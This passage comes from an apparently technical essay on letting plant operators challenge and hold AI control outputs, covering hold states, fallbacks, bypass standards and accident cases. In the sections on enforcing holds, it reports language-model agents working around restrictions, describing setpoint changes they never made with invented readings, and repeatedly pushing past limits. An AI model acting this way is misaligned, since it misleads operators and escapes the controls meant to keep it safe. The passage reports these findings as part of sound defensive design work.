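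A 1999 fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California shows these pressures. Workers were replacing piping on a running unit when naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped and caught fire, killing four of them. Management said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Chemical Safety Board replied that stopping a job under way requires a worker to be assertive, perhaps against a supervisor's direct instructions, while idle contractors and equipment cost the company money.

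A challenge relieves some of this pressure because it leaves no crew idle and goes to a reviewer whose job is to receive it. But the operator at 02:12 is still contradicting a system that management paid for, under his or her own name. Nobody has measured whether people find it easier to object to software than to a colleague.

### Protection from reprisal

The strongest protections come from union contracts. At the Delaware City refinery, a 2021 agreement lets any employee stop a job they believe in good faith is unsafe. Nobody affected loses pay, seniority or benefits, even if it is later found that there was no hazard. In the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs' contract, a worker whose claim the company rejects stays off the disputed job while an arbitrator decides whether the condition was unsafe and whether the worker acted in good faith. Both agreements protect workers who turn out to be wrong.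 This is essential because most challenges may be mistaken, and in the reactor example a 1% chance of being right was enough to justify one.

It is harder to say how well such agreements work. The Steelworkers dedicate their guide to Gerard Borne, who led the effort by the local union and management to develop a stop-work process at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, but they give no figures for how often workers used the process or what it prevented. They also acknowledge that there are few studies of such programmes in the United States.

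AI also allows a less visible kind of reprisal. Software can count how often each operator challenges an output and measure how much each hold reduces production. A manager who ranked operators on those numbers could discourage challenges without disciplining anyone. A no-reprisal rule for AI should therefore bar the use of individual challenge counts in appraisals, except in proven cases of bad faith.

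### Errors that nobody notices

Protection from reprisal won't lead operators to challenge an AI output they believe. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Researchers often measure it by looking for cases where a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, recommends this method because it separates automation bias from other errors of judgement. The method leaves out a second kind of error, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing West Point with the general public, acknowledges that limitation. The stuck level sensor could produce both kinds of error, since the optimiser makes a wrong proposal and the alarm stays silent.

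It is uncertain how strong automation bias would be in a control room. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Plant operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so the laboratory results probably overstate the problem for them. It is also unclear whether a five-minute deadline would make the bias worse, because *Stuck on Suggestions* describes conflicting findings on time pressure.

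*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested 47 people handling faults in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Everyone had on-screen procedures, and one group also had AI suggestions. The AI group reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing. They also looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. The plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups.

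*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator with 92 participants in four groups, and analysed 87 of them. Most were chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. AI support sped up recovery from the two simpler faults. In the hardest fault, which came with a flood of alarms, it made no significant difference to the error rate. This study and the one by Abbas and colleagues probably share some participants, so they do not count as two independent confirmations. Their findings on overall performance also differ: Abbas and colleagues found it better without AI when averaged across all the faults, while Amazu and colleagues found it better with AI in the simpler ones.

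Neither experiment tested automation bias, because the AI suggestions were meant to be right. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggestions as the ideal response and scored participants partly on how closely they followed them. The lower situational awareness is still a concern, since an operator has to know roughly what the plant is doing to notice that a proposal doesn't fit. A site could test whether its operators catch errors by mixing a few wrong proposals with the good ones on its own training simulator. Counting the challenges would show how many errors got through, and asking the operators afterwards would help to distinguish those who missed an error from those who saw it and kept quiet.

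## How a challenged action is held

When the operator challenges the feed increase at 02:12, the feed stays at 100 tonnes an hour, but the rest of the plant keeps changing. Suppose the optimiser proposed 108 because the unit upstream will increase to that rate at 02:15. The tank between the two units will then gain 8 tonnes an hour, and if it has room for 24 tonnes, it will be full at 05:15. A hold that is harmless at 02:15 can become a hazard before the shift ends, so it needs a defined way to end.

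### The states of a hold

An unchallenged AI output goes straight from proposed to in effect. A challenge adds five states, and the site has to decide who can move an output from one state to the next.

| Change of state | Who can cause it | In the feed example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed to held | Anyone entitled to challenge, or an automatic check | The operator presses the button at 02:12 |
| Held to released | The reviewer | The feed rises to 108 |
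| Held to changed | The reviewer | The feed rises to 104 while a technician reads the level at the reactor |
| Held to cancelled | The reviewer | The feed stays at 100 |
| Held to expired | Nobody, since the deadline passes | The site's expiry rule applies |

Many people can start a hold, but only the reviewer can decide to end it. The operator may withdraw the objection, perhaps because the level trace has started to move, but the reviewer still has to release the increase. Otherwise a supervisor who disliked the hold could end it by pressing the operator to withdraw the objection. The AI system must not be able to end the hold either, even by withdrawing its proposal and issuing a new one.

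Before a late release takes effect, the software should also check the proposal against current conditions, or the reviewer can cancel the proposal and let the optimiser recalculate. The optimiser calculated the feed rate of 108 from conditions at 02:10. By 04:30 the upstream tank would hold 18 more tonnes, and a different feed rate might be better.

The expiry rule determines what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, suggests that software waiting for a person's approval should notify the person again, proceed with a safe default or abort gracefully. A second notification makes sense, but the tank keeps filling while the system tries to reach the reviewer. A safe default would be to cancel the feed increase and slow the upstream unit to 100 tonnes an hour. Releasing the increase because nobody answered would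 defeat the purpose of the challenge.

### Enforcing the hold outside the AI system

The hold on the increase should be in software that the AI system cannot change, on the only route between the system and the equipment. Telling the system to wait might work for a conventional optimiser with a pause switch, but an agent built on a language model receives the instruction as one more piece of text and may not follow it. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

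*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement on a real test plant in South Korea that dries air for industrial dry rooms. Language-model agents could change setpoints only through a separate safety layer. For each command, the layer checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command.

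The agents made 14 live runs and brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of them. Every setpoint change went through the safety layer, which refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Of the refused commands, 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one changed the setpoint too much in a single step. Many of the refusals came from trial and error, because the agents had to learn from them which setpoint they could use. In one run, the agent kept requesting more change after it had reached the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

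The agents' own accounts would have been a poor way to check whether a setpoint had changed. In at least four runs, their responses described changes that never happened. One agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes while its responses listed five changes, four of them with invented confirming readings. An operator's screen should therefore read the feed setpoint from the control system and show that it is still 100. These were short runs at one plant, and nobody changed a setting by hand, so they did not test the check for recent human changes.

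*OperAItor* (2026), a design for AI agents that respond to faults in chemical processes, also separates proposing from acting. The agent can send at most three commands at a time, and other stages decide whether to carry them out. The agent cannot retune controllers, write directly to plant inputs, change protection limits or bypass the safety system. The software returns unknown, malformed or out-of-range commands to the agent for correction. A held command should not go back this way, because the agent might change its value until it passed.

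Qin and colleagues prove that no request can get around their control layer if the robot accepts commands only from that layer. The result follows almost directly from this assumption, which would be hard to satisfy in a refinery. Engineers would have to find every way the feed setpoint can change, including through laptops, suppliers' remote connections and the production planning system.

A challenged AI-generated work order can be held in the maintenance system, which can block the job from being issued. The system can't recall a sheet that a crew has already printed, so a supervisor also has to contact the crew.

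### Repeated, linked and duplicate commands

At 02:20 the optimiser may propose 108 again, or 107, or the first of eight increases of one tonne each. Until the reviewer decides, the hold should therefore cover any AI-generated increase in this feed and any other proposal based on the doubtful level reading. The software should add repeated proposals to the existing challenge so that the reviewer gets only one case.

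Linked commands are harder to hold, because one may be unsafe without the other. An optimiser's plan may increase the cooling along with the feed, since more feed produces more heat. If the hold stops only the feed increase, the extra cooling makes the reactor too cold. Unreacted material can then build up and react all at once when the reactor warms. A challenge to one command should therefore hold the whole plan until the reviewer decides which parts can safely go ahead alone. If the cooling has already increased, someone has to bring it back down.

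Joo and Kim's live runs show that agents may well propose linked changes. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's operating notes recommend adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents were following sensible advice, but the run did not allow them to change that setpoint.

Another AI system might send the same command, such as a production scheduler that has no record of the challenge and sets the feed to 108 to meet the day's plan. If every command passes through one gate, the hold applies whatever the source. Qin and colleagues cover only a single agent and leave equipment shared by several agents for later work.

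The hold should work differently for people, because locking operators out of the controls would be dangerous in an emergency. But if a colleague enters 108 by hand because the AI-written plan on the desk gives that value, the held output still takes effect, so the screen should show the hold and ask for confirmation. If the colleague confirms, the new value counts as an override in their own name.

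### What runs the plant during a hold

The fallback is whatever runs the process while an output is on hold. There are four main options.

| Fallback | When it suits | How it can fail | In the feed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last approved value | The plant is steady and the value is recent | Something else changes, or the value was already bad | Feed stays at 100 and the upstream tank fills |
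| Conventional control | Tuned controllers are ready to take over | They use the same faulty sensor, or the upset is too severe | The level loop goes on using the suspect reading |
| Manual control | Few things need adjusting, and slowly | The operator is overloaded or out of practice | The operator sets the outflow by hand to match the inflow |
| Orderly shutdown | Nothing else keeps the plant within limits | Shutdown and restart have hazards of their own | A last resort if the tank is nearly full |

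Keeping the last approved value is the simplest option and a good start for the feed, but the level loop still controls the outlet valve. If pressure downstream rises and the outflow drops to 97 tonnes an hour, the reactor will gain 3 tonnes an hour while its level reading stays flat. The operator should switch the outlet valve to manual and adjust it until the flow meters on either side of the reactor match. The hold needs two fallbacks, one for the feed and one for the sensor.

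*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows another problem with using the last approved value. In a simulated distillation column, a language model set purity targets every five minutes. A software gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes under each new target, and checked the forecast against nine limits. If the forecast broke any of them, the gate blocked the target and used the last approved one.

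Under one set of conditions, the model tended to adopt whatever purity the column had drifted to as its new target. The gate reduced the typical accumulated error from 6.4 to about 0.5, close to the 0.4 of a conventional predictive controller. But it allowed the early drift because each small step looked safe over 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a target, the last accepted value had drifted too. When the model then proposed returning to the original target, the gate rejected it as physically impossible to reach from the column's current state.

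Under another set of conditions, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and the runs ended because there was no earlier accepted value to use. A design mistake caused the blocks, because the required purity was exactly on the safety limit. A fairly simple remedy for both problems is for engineers to store a value they have approved themselves before an AI system takes over. The reviewer can then choose that value if the recent ones look suspect.

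Conventional control may work better than the AI system. In Rosenthal's tests, the predictive controller kept the column steady against disturbances with about a tenth of the language model's error. The language model did nearly three times better at moving the column to its target from an unusual starting point, though tests with a second model did not confirm this. If the same pattern holds in real plants, switching to conventional control will have the smallest disadvantage in steady running and the largest during a change of operating conditions.

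In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies advised operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds at which a plant defaults to non-AI systems, for example when AI outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They also advised operators to define a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. The agencies recommend adding AI failures to existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system, and asking suppliers to give operators control over disabling AI features.

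Some of the advice would make holds easier to enforce. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving it lasting access to that network. An AI system connected this way can't change a setpoint by itself, so a hold only has to stop people from following its advice. Where AI does update the control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds or a second sensor to signal when a human should step in. In the reactor, software could compare the level with the difference between inflow and outflow, and hold any feed increase when the two disagree.

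The guidance gives no figures for how poorly an AI system must perform before the plant switches, or for how fast the switch should happen. It also focuses on systems that are failing in general, whereas a challenge concerns a single output. A site could use the number of upheld challenges to decide when to switch. For example, if reviewers uphold three challenges to the optimiser in a week, the plant returns to conventional control until engineers find the cause.

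The agencies warn that the skills needed for manual control fade, and they want staff to practise checking AI outputs with other instruments and their own senses. At the reactor, the operator has one valve to set and two flow meters to watch. Taking over nine setpoints during an upset would be much harder.

Shutdown is the fallback that requires the least knowledge of what has gone wrong. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes AI agents that test their corrective actions in a simulation and revise those that fail. If the agents find no safe plan in the time allowed, the safety system takes over. This handover makes sense as a last step, but a plant that used it for every unresolved challenge would shut down far too often.

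### Is holding always the cautious choice?

Holding a challenged action can allow a trip that the AI output would have prevented, even though keeping things as they are seems cautious. Alhazmi tested how a language model handles such situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and a stripper. The plant is unstable without control, and it trips if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, the reactor gets too hot, or a vessel gets too full or too empty.

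Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. In five scenarios, basic control could handle the disturbance alone. In another five, the disturbance drove the plant towards a trip. The other three required a different grade of product, which basic control could not achieve accurately.

The language model worked above the basic control loops and could not move a valve directly. Alarms and regular checks triggered it up to 12 times an episode, and each time it could take one action. It could change one of nine setpoints within limits, switch on one of two protective control functions that engineers had already designed, start one of four approved procedures such as a 25% production cut, order a shutdown, or do nothing.

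Software checked each proposal against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and protective functions, it also simulated the next six hours twice, once with the action and once without. It rejected an action that would cause the plant to trip, make it trip more than six minutes sooner, or cut a safety margin too far. The model could then revise its proposal once.

| What ran above basic control | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Trips |
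|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 15 |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 |

The plant tripped under basic control in all 15 episodes with a severe disturbance, so it would have tripped each time if workers had held every AI action and fallen back on basic control. In one of these episodes, an alarm triggered the model 2.9 hours into the episode, and the plant tripped under basic control at about six hours. A reviewer would have had three hours at most, and probably less, since a correction takes time to work.

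The engineered control also had no trips, so holding the AI's actions would have been safe with that control as the fallback. In the 15 severe episodes, a simple rule table did as well as the best model, although the table identified the cause in only two episodes and the model identified it at some point in all 15. The plant survived because protective functions that basic control left off were switched on. A person or a rule could have switched them on, so holding was dangerous mostly because the fallback was weak.

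Some of the results favour holding actions. Three of the 156 episodes run with AI ended in a trip. In one, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that basic control could handle alone, and a hold on its actions would have prevented the trip. Across all four AI set-ups, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, though only the one that ended in a trip did serious harm. The software had approved every action that led to the three trips. In at least two of them, the harm built up over a series of actions that each looked acceptable, so workers should be able to challenge a pattern of actions as well as a single output.

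The best model still kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes when Alhazmi removed the software checks. This suggests that the model made good decisions in these scenarios, but 39 episodes cannot rule out rare bad decisions. Even if the episodes were fully independent, zero trips would be consistent with a true trip rate of about 7%.

Alhazmi tested all of this in simulation, on one process, without human operators for comparison. The plant already had protective functions that could resolve the severe cases. Alhazmi also simulated no sensor faults, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle a stuck level sensor. The check that compares acting with holding would probably fail in the reactor example, because its simulation starts from the plant's measurements. It would start with the false level and find nothing wrong with the feed increase. In other cases, the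 check could still help a reviewer by showing how long the plant could last without the AI's action.

### Actions that need a ready fallback

A fallback is ready if it can take over at once, doesn't depend on the data in dispute, and has worked in a recent test with the people on shift. Without a ready fallback, the procedure should not allow some AI actions to be held, because holding them could do more harm than letting them proceed.

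Corrections to an upset already under way are the clearest case, as Alhazmi's 15 trips show. The plant needs engineered protections or a rule table that can replace such a correction before workers can hold it. Protective outputs raise the same problem more acutely.

Qin and colleagues point out that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves its state. Engineers should therefore mark the points where each sequence can safely stop, and a hold placed during a sequence should take effect at the next of these points.

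Where AI controls a process continuously, as at the Fadhili gas plant, a conventional controller needs to be on standby. The AI agents there constantly adjust the unit, so the last value may make sense only as part of a series of moves. The first actions after a startup also need care, because there may be no earlier value to keep.

If a site finds it has no ready fallback for one of these actions, it should require a person's approval before the AI system takes that action until the fallback exists, rather than ban challenges to it. Workers could still override the action or stop the work, and the reviewer could examine the objection while the action continues. The feed increase doesn't need this restriction because the reactor has run at 100 tonnes an hour all night, the operator can match the flows by hand, and the upstream unit can slow down before the tank is full.

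## When the AI output is the safeguard

Suppose the AI system at 02:10 had instead warned that the reactor was overfilling and begun to cut the feed from 100 to 90 tonnes an hour. An operator who disbelieved the warning and put the cut on hold would keep the feed at a rate that might already be dangerous. A hold on an alarm, an automatic stop or a refused permit removes a protection, while a hold on a proposal to raise output usually leaves every protection in place.

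The invented costs of the feed increase show how large this asymmetry is. A 1% chance that the proposal was wrong was enough to justify holding it. With the same figures, obeying a false warning costs $500 and suspending a true one costs $50,000, so the operator should suspend the warning only if the chance that it is true is below about 1%. Few people in a control room could be 99% sure that a warning is false, even after ten false warnings in a row.

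Anyone may still challenge a protective output, but the default therefore has to change so that the output stays in force until the reviewer decides. Suspending it before then is a bypass and should follow industry's existing rules for bypassing a protection. Engineers wrote those rules for trip sensors, relief valves and interlocks, so they apply to AI by analogy.

### Which AI outputs count as protection

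An output's effect matters more than its subject. An AI proposal to raise an alarm limit concerns safety, but it weakens a protection, so a challenge should put it on hold as usual.

Some outputs protect one thing and endanger another. If an AI system stops a cooling pump because its bearings are overheating, it protects the pump but may let the reactor overheat. The site should classify such outputs in advance by the worst hazard they affect, and in this case let the operator restart the pump without waiting for a review.

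HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* separates general alarms, such as those about product quality, from "highly managed" alarms, which a site relies on in its safety case to reduce the risk of a major accident. Highly managed alarms need more documentation, training and testing. If the site claims that an alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

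Most AI alarms would probably be classed as general alarms, since cautious designers give AI no safety credit. But people come to rely on them anyway. The National Law Review, a legal news site, warns American manufacturers that basic safety practices can slip if employees assume the system will catch a problem. If a site stops its hourly walk past a compressor after installing AI cameras, it depends on those cameras, even if its safety documents give them no credit. Bypass rules should cover any AI output the site credits with reducing risk, and any that has replaced a human check.

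### Chevron's rules for a bypass

Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) is a company standard for temporarily disabling safety equipment. Wafra Joint Operations' *Bypassing Critical Equipment*, a standard on Chevron's website for contractors, has a similar scope and covers employees and contractors. Chevron's main requirements can be adapted fairly easily to an AI alarm that detects gas leaks.

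| Chevron's requirement | The same step for an AI gas alarm |
|---|---|
| Consider alternatives to the bypass | Clean the sensor or correct the alarm limit first |
| Assess the hazard and add safeguards | Work out what else would reveal a leak |
| Obtain written authorisation for a set period | Someone with authority signs for this alarm only, until a stated time |
| If no equivalent device exists, have a qualified person monitor continually | A technician stays in the area with a portable gas detector |
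| Mark the bypass visibly | The screen shows the alarm as suspended |
| Tell the next shift and affected crews | The incoming operator and anyone working nearby hear about it |
| Validate the return to service | Someone releases test gas and confirms that the alarm sounds |

Marking a suspension is especially important for AI alarms. If the screen does not show that a gas alarm is suspended, a colleague will take its silence to mean that there is no gas.

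Chevron also prohibits bypassing a critical protection during an upset "in order to maintain production". The ban covers only that purpose, so a crew could still disable a protection for another reason, such as reaching a safe state, if it met the other requirements. This leaves some room for abuse, because shutdowns have hazards of their own and a crew that wants to keep producing can often argue that continuing to run is the safe choice. For AI safeguards, engineers should list in advance the few alarms and stops that operators may bypass in an upset, with the reason for each.

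The standard exempts startup overrides that switch the protection back on automatically after a delay, as Wafra's does. It also exempts sensor testing and maintenance if the bypass lasts no more than 30 minutes, no other bypass is active in the area, the field and the control room stay in constant contact, and a documented procedure exists. A similar exemption would suit cleaning a camera lens. A timer outside the AI system should restore the protection, because a faulty system can't be relied on to determine when it is fit to return to service. Any bypass that lasts more than 72 hours has to go through Chevron's formal process for changes to the plant.

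Substitute monitoring is the hardest requirement to meet because the stand-in must provide "the same level of protection" by hand. A technician with a portable detector might manage that for a slow leak in one small area. Nobody could match an AI system that monitors hundreds of measurements at once, so the site would need another safeguard or have to stop the equipment.

### What IEC 61511 asks of a bypass

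IEC 61511 is the international standard for protection systems in the process industries. The trade site Instrumentation Tools quotes its main clauses on bypasses. Plants often call a bypass an override, which can be confusing because overriding an AI output, as meant here, need not disable any protection.

Under the standard, a plant may keep running with a protective device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Compensating measures are planned, documented ways of managing the risk while the protection is degraded. Operators need to know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication and a log entry. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, quotes another clause requiring key locks, passwords or similar protection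 against unauthorised use of the bypass switches.

A bypass must also leave alarms and manual shutdown working, so that operators still see the measurement while the automatic trip is disabled. This rule is worth copying for AI. If a camera system has a single off switch, suspending its automatic stop also ends its warnings and recordings, and people nearby lose more protection than necessary.

### A gas well with the alarms off

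The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has investigated accidents in which workers had disabled a protection. Its *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019) describes a fire that killed five workers in Oklahoma in January 2018. On a drilling rig, the weight of the mud in the hole should keep gas out. If gas gets in anyway, the crew has to notice, usually because more mud comes out than expected, and close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well.

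| Time | Event | Volume gained, in barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January, 06:30 | Gas starts to enter the well during drilling | |
| 18:30 | The driller turns off the whole alarm system | |
| 18:30 to 23:00 | The crew pulls pipe out of the horizontal section | 20 |
| 23:00 to 01:00 | The crew circulates mud | 14 |
| 01:00 to 05:00 | The crew pulls pipe out of the vertical section | 23 |
| 05:00 to 06:10 | Work continues at the surface | 31 |
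| 06:10 to 08:00 | The crew closes the well, and pressure builds up unnoticed | |
| 08:00 to 08:36 | The crew reopens the well and tests new tools | 119 |
| 22 January, 08:36 | The well blows out | |

The system stayed off for 14 hours, except for 20 seconds in the morning when the day driller turned the alarms on and off again. This timeline comes from the software supplier's internal logs, which the supplier had never compiled in this way before and had not validated.

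The CSB does not know why both drillers turned the alarms off, but considers nuisance alarms a likely reason. Most of the alarms that would have sounded that night had nothing to do with the gas. Patterson-UTI, the drilling contractor, had no procedure for setting the limits during operations other than drilling. The CSB concluded that the system would not have warned the drillers effectively even if left on. Turning the alarms off therefore does not by itself explain the blowout. The case is better evidence that people give up on badly configured alarms, and that disabling them is dangerous when no adequate check takes their place.

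Other checks existed. Company policy required the crew to stop periodically and see whether the well was still flowing, but they made only two of the 27 required checks on this well and the previous one. The night driller compared mud volumes for each batch of pipe on an electronic form he had taught himself to use. He did not follow the running total, so he missed small differences that added up to 20 barrels. Neither check would have met Chevron's test for substitute monitoring.

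The Board proposed matching the alarms to the operation. For example, the system could turn off the mud-pit alarms whenever the pits are not in use, and drillers could choose the right set of alarms with one icon on the screen. The International Association of Drilling Contractors has since published guidelines on such alarms, according to a CSB follow-up.

### An interlock that refused permission

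CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) covers an accident at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in August 2008. According to EHS Today, an interlock prevented operators from adding residue containing methomyl, a highly reactive insecticide, to a treatment vessel until the vessel held clean solvent at a minimum safe temperature. The closest AI counterpart is a system that refuses permission to proceed.

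The plant was restarting after a long outage, and operators had too little training on its new control system. While dealing with several equipment faults, they forgot to add the solvent. The interlock should have caught the mistake, but it was bypassed, as it had been in earlier operations with managers' knowledge, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The concentrated methomyl began a reaction that nobody could stop. Control room staff sent two workers to find out why the pressure was rising, and they were near the vessel when it exploded at about 22:35. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

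The CSB lists other causes, including malfunctioning equipment and an inadequate safety review before startup. Still, the managers knew about earlier bypasses, which shows that approval alone gives little protection. A proper bypass would have required someone to confirm, before any methomyl went in, that the vessel contained warm solvent. Likewise, if staff routinely bypass an AI system's permit refusals, each approved exception should include a check for the hazard the system was guarding against, such as a hand-held gas test before welding.

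CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) covers a fire in Texas four months after the Oklahoma blowout. The safety issues it identifies include disabled interlocks and alarm management.

### Won't people just switch it off?

Strict bypass rules could backfire on an AI system that raises many false alarms. If suspending one alarm takes an hour of paperwork, a busy operator may turn the whole system off or learn to ignore it. The Oklahoma drillers may have turned their whole system off. A conference paper quoted in the CSB report found that modern offshore rigs generate from 6,000 to more than 50,000 alarms in seven days. The upper end is about five a minute, too many for anyone to respond sensibly to each one.

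A rule can't make people trust a bad alarm, as the objection says, but letting individuals switch it off leaves the hazard in place and gives engineers no reason to repair anything. A better rule would treat frequent false alarms as a defect that the site has to fix by a set date. The site should also make suspending a single alarm easier than any broader override. On the Oklahoma rig, the driller could silence one alarm, mute the horn for all of them or shut down the entire system from the same screen. Total shutdown should need a key or a second person, while suspending one alarm with a substitute check should take a minute or two.

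CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to understand how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. When the events it detects are rare, a system that is nearly always right can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm.

### A press that stops 20 times a shift

In a hypothetical case, an AI camera system watches the back of a metal-stamping press. The press has all the legally required guards, and the camera is there to detect people who reach round the rear guard to free scrap. The National Law Review notes that under American rules such tools can supplement required guards but not replace them. In an eight-hour shift the press makes 5,000 strokes and the camera stops it 20 times, 19 of them when nobody is there. Each stop lasts three minutes, so the false stops take up 57 minutes, or about 12% of the shift.

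The camera wrongly stops 19 of the 4,999 safe strokes, or less than 0.4%. Yet 95% of its stops are false, because somebody reaches in only once in 5,000 strokes.

The operator could override each stop by looking behind the press, seeing nobody and restarting it. This is fairly safe at first, because the press has already stopped and the danger lies in restarting it while someone is still reaching in. But by the nineteenth time they find nobody, the operator may no longer be looking carefully. If operators miss one real case in ten, in line with HSE's rule of thumb for well-designed systems, the press will restart with a person in the way once every ten shifts, unless that person has pulled back. Operators would probably miss more than that when 95% of stops are false. The site would also collect about 400 override entries in a month of 20 shifts, which few people would read.

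If someone unplugs the camera without telling anyone, production recovers immediately, but about 20 times a month a person will reach into the running press and the machine won't stop.

The third option is a single, time-limited suspension with a compensating measure. For example, after the fifth false stop, the operator reports the fault, and a supervisor authorises suspending only the automatic stop until a technician can repair the camera the next day. The camera continues to flash a warning light and make a record each time it would have stopped the press.

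A colleague with a stop button fails Chevron's test as a compensating measure, because a stroke takes about a second and nobody can be relied on to react in time. The site should instead bolt a panel over the gap and have workers clear scrap only at planned stops, with the power locked off. Four three-minute stops would take 12 minutes a shift, compared with an hour for the camera's 20 stops. If no panel fits, the press should stay off until the repair is done. A tag on the controls shows that the camera is suspended, and the operator tells the next shift. Before the camera returns to service, a technician runs the press empty, pushes a dummy hand into the gap and checks that the press stops.

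The recordings can show what causes the false stops. If 15 of the 19 came from a lamp reflecting off oily metal, shading the lamp would leave four false stops and one real one. Making the camera less sensitive would be quicker, but if that also made it miss one real case in five, four people a month would reach in undetected.

Overriding each false stop individually is better than suspending the camera when false stops are rare. If there is only one a week, the operator can look properly each time, and the protection lost by suspending the camera would outweigh the trouble saved. Each site should decide how many false stops trigger a suspension and repair before the camera goes live.

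The National Law Review also suggests that people, not AI, make the final decision to stop or restart work. That is good advice for restarts, but applying it to stops would defeat the purpose of the camera, because the press would keep running while someone decided.

If the false stops return after the repair, the site should not keep renewing the suspension. The panel may well be better protection than the camera was. If so, the site can make the panel permanent and remove the camera, after the same formal review as any other lasting change to the press.

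## The named reviewer and the deadline

The challenge at 02:12 keeps the feed at 100 tonnes an hour and alerts the reviewer, who must decide whether to allow the increase. Few people are on site at that hour, and most of them have some stake in the decision. A site should therefore choose its reviewers in advance, using four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A test in the feed example |
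|---|---|---|
| Authority | The decision takes effect without anyone else's approval | Can this person keep the feed at 100 until morning? |
| Competence | The person knows the process and its hazards | Does this person know what an overfilled reactor does? |
| Primary evidence | The person can check instruments and get field readings | Can this person send a technician to the reactor? |
| Independence | The person didn't set up the AI system and loses nothing by stopping it | Does this person's bonus depend on tonight's production? |

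Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A reviewer who has to phone the production manager before keeping the feed down is in that position, because the production manager makes the decision.

Knowledge of the reactor matters more than knowledge of the software. A chemical engineer who has never seen the optimiser's code can settle the question with two flow meters and a technician. Seniority is only a rough guide to competence. Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. That rule suits work the senior people have done themselves, but the most senior person on a plant's night shift may know the neighbouring unit much better than this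 one.

The primary evidence is the raw level trace, the flow meters and whatever the technician finds at the reactor. The optimiser's explanation doesn't count, because it starts from the same level reading as the proposal. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an AI answer can gain false authority by citing documents that don't support it. If the proposal cites the operating manual, the reviewer should open the manual to check that it supports the proposal.

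An independent reviewer cannot be the engineer who tuned the optimiser, the supplier's support desk, or the person who raised the challenge. An operator who can settle the matter alone is overriding the AI. Reviewers need the same protection from reprisal as challengers, because upholding a challenge also reduces production.

### Ultimate work authority on offshore rigs

The closest existing model for the reviewer is the official who decides when work may resume under the US offshore rule on stop work authority. This person must be on the facility and hold "ultimate work authority", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as the authority to make final decisions about activities and operations there. The company must make sure everyone knows who holds it at all times, including when it passes to someone else. If a mobile rig is working over a fixed platform, one person holds it for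 both. The decision to resume work must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the US offshore regulator, added these requirements after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. It explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2013). The Bureau rejected one commenter's proposal that the immediate task supervisor authorise the restart, because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for safety across the whole facility. It also rejected a proposal to let the holder be elsewhere when a platform has no permanent crew. It did agree that a company may assign the authority to a position instead of a named individual, which commenters said would avoid confusion at crew changes.

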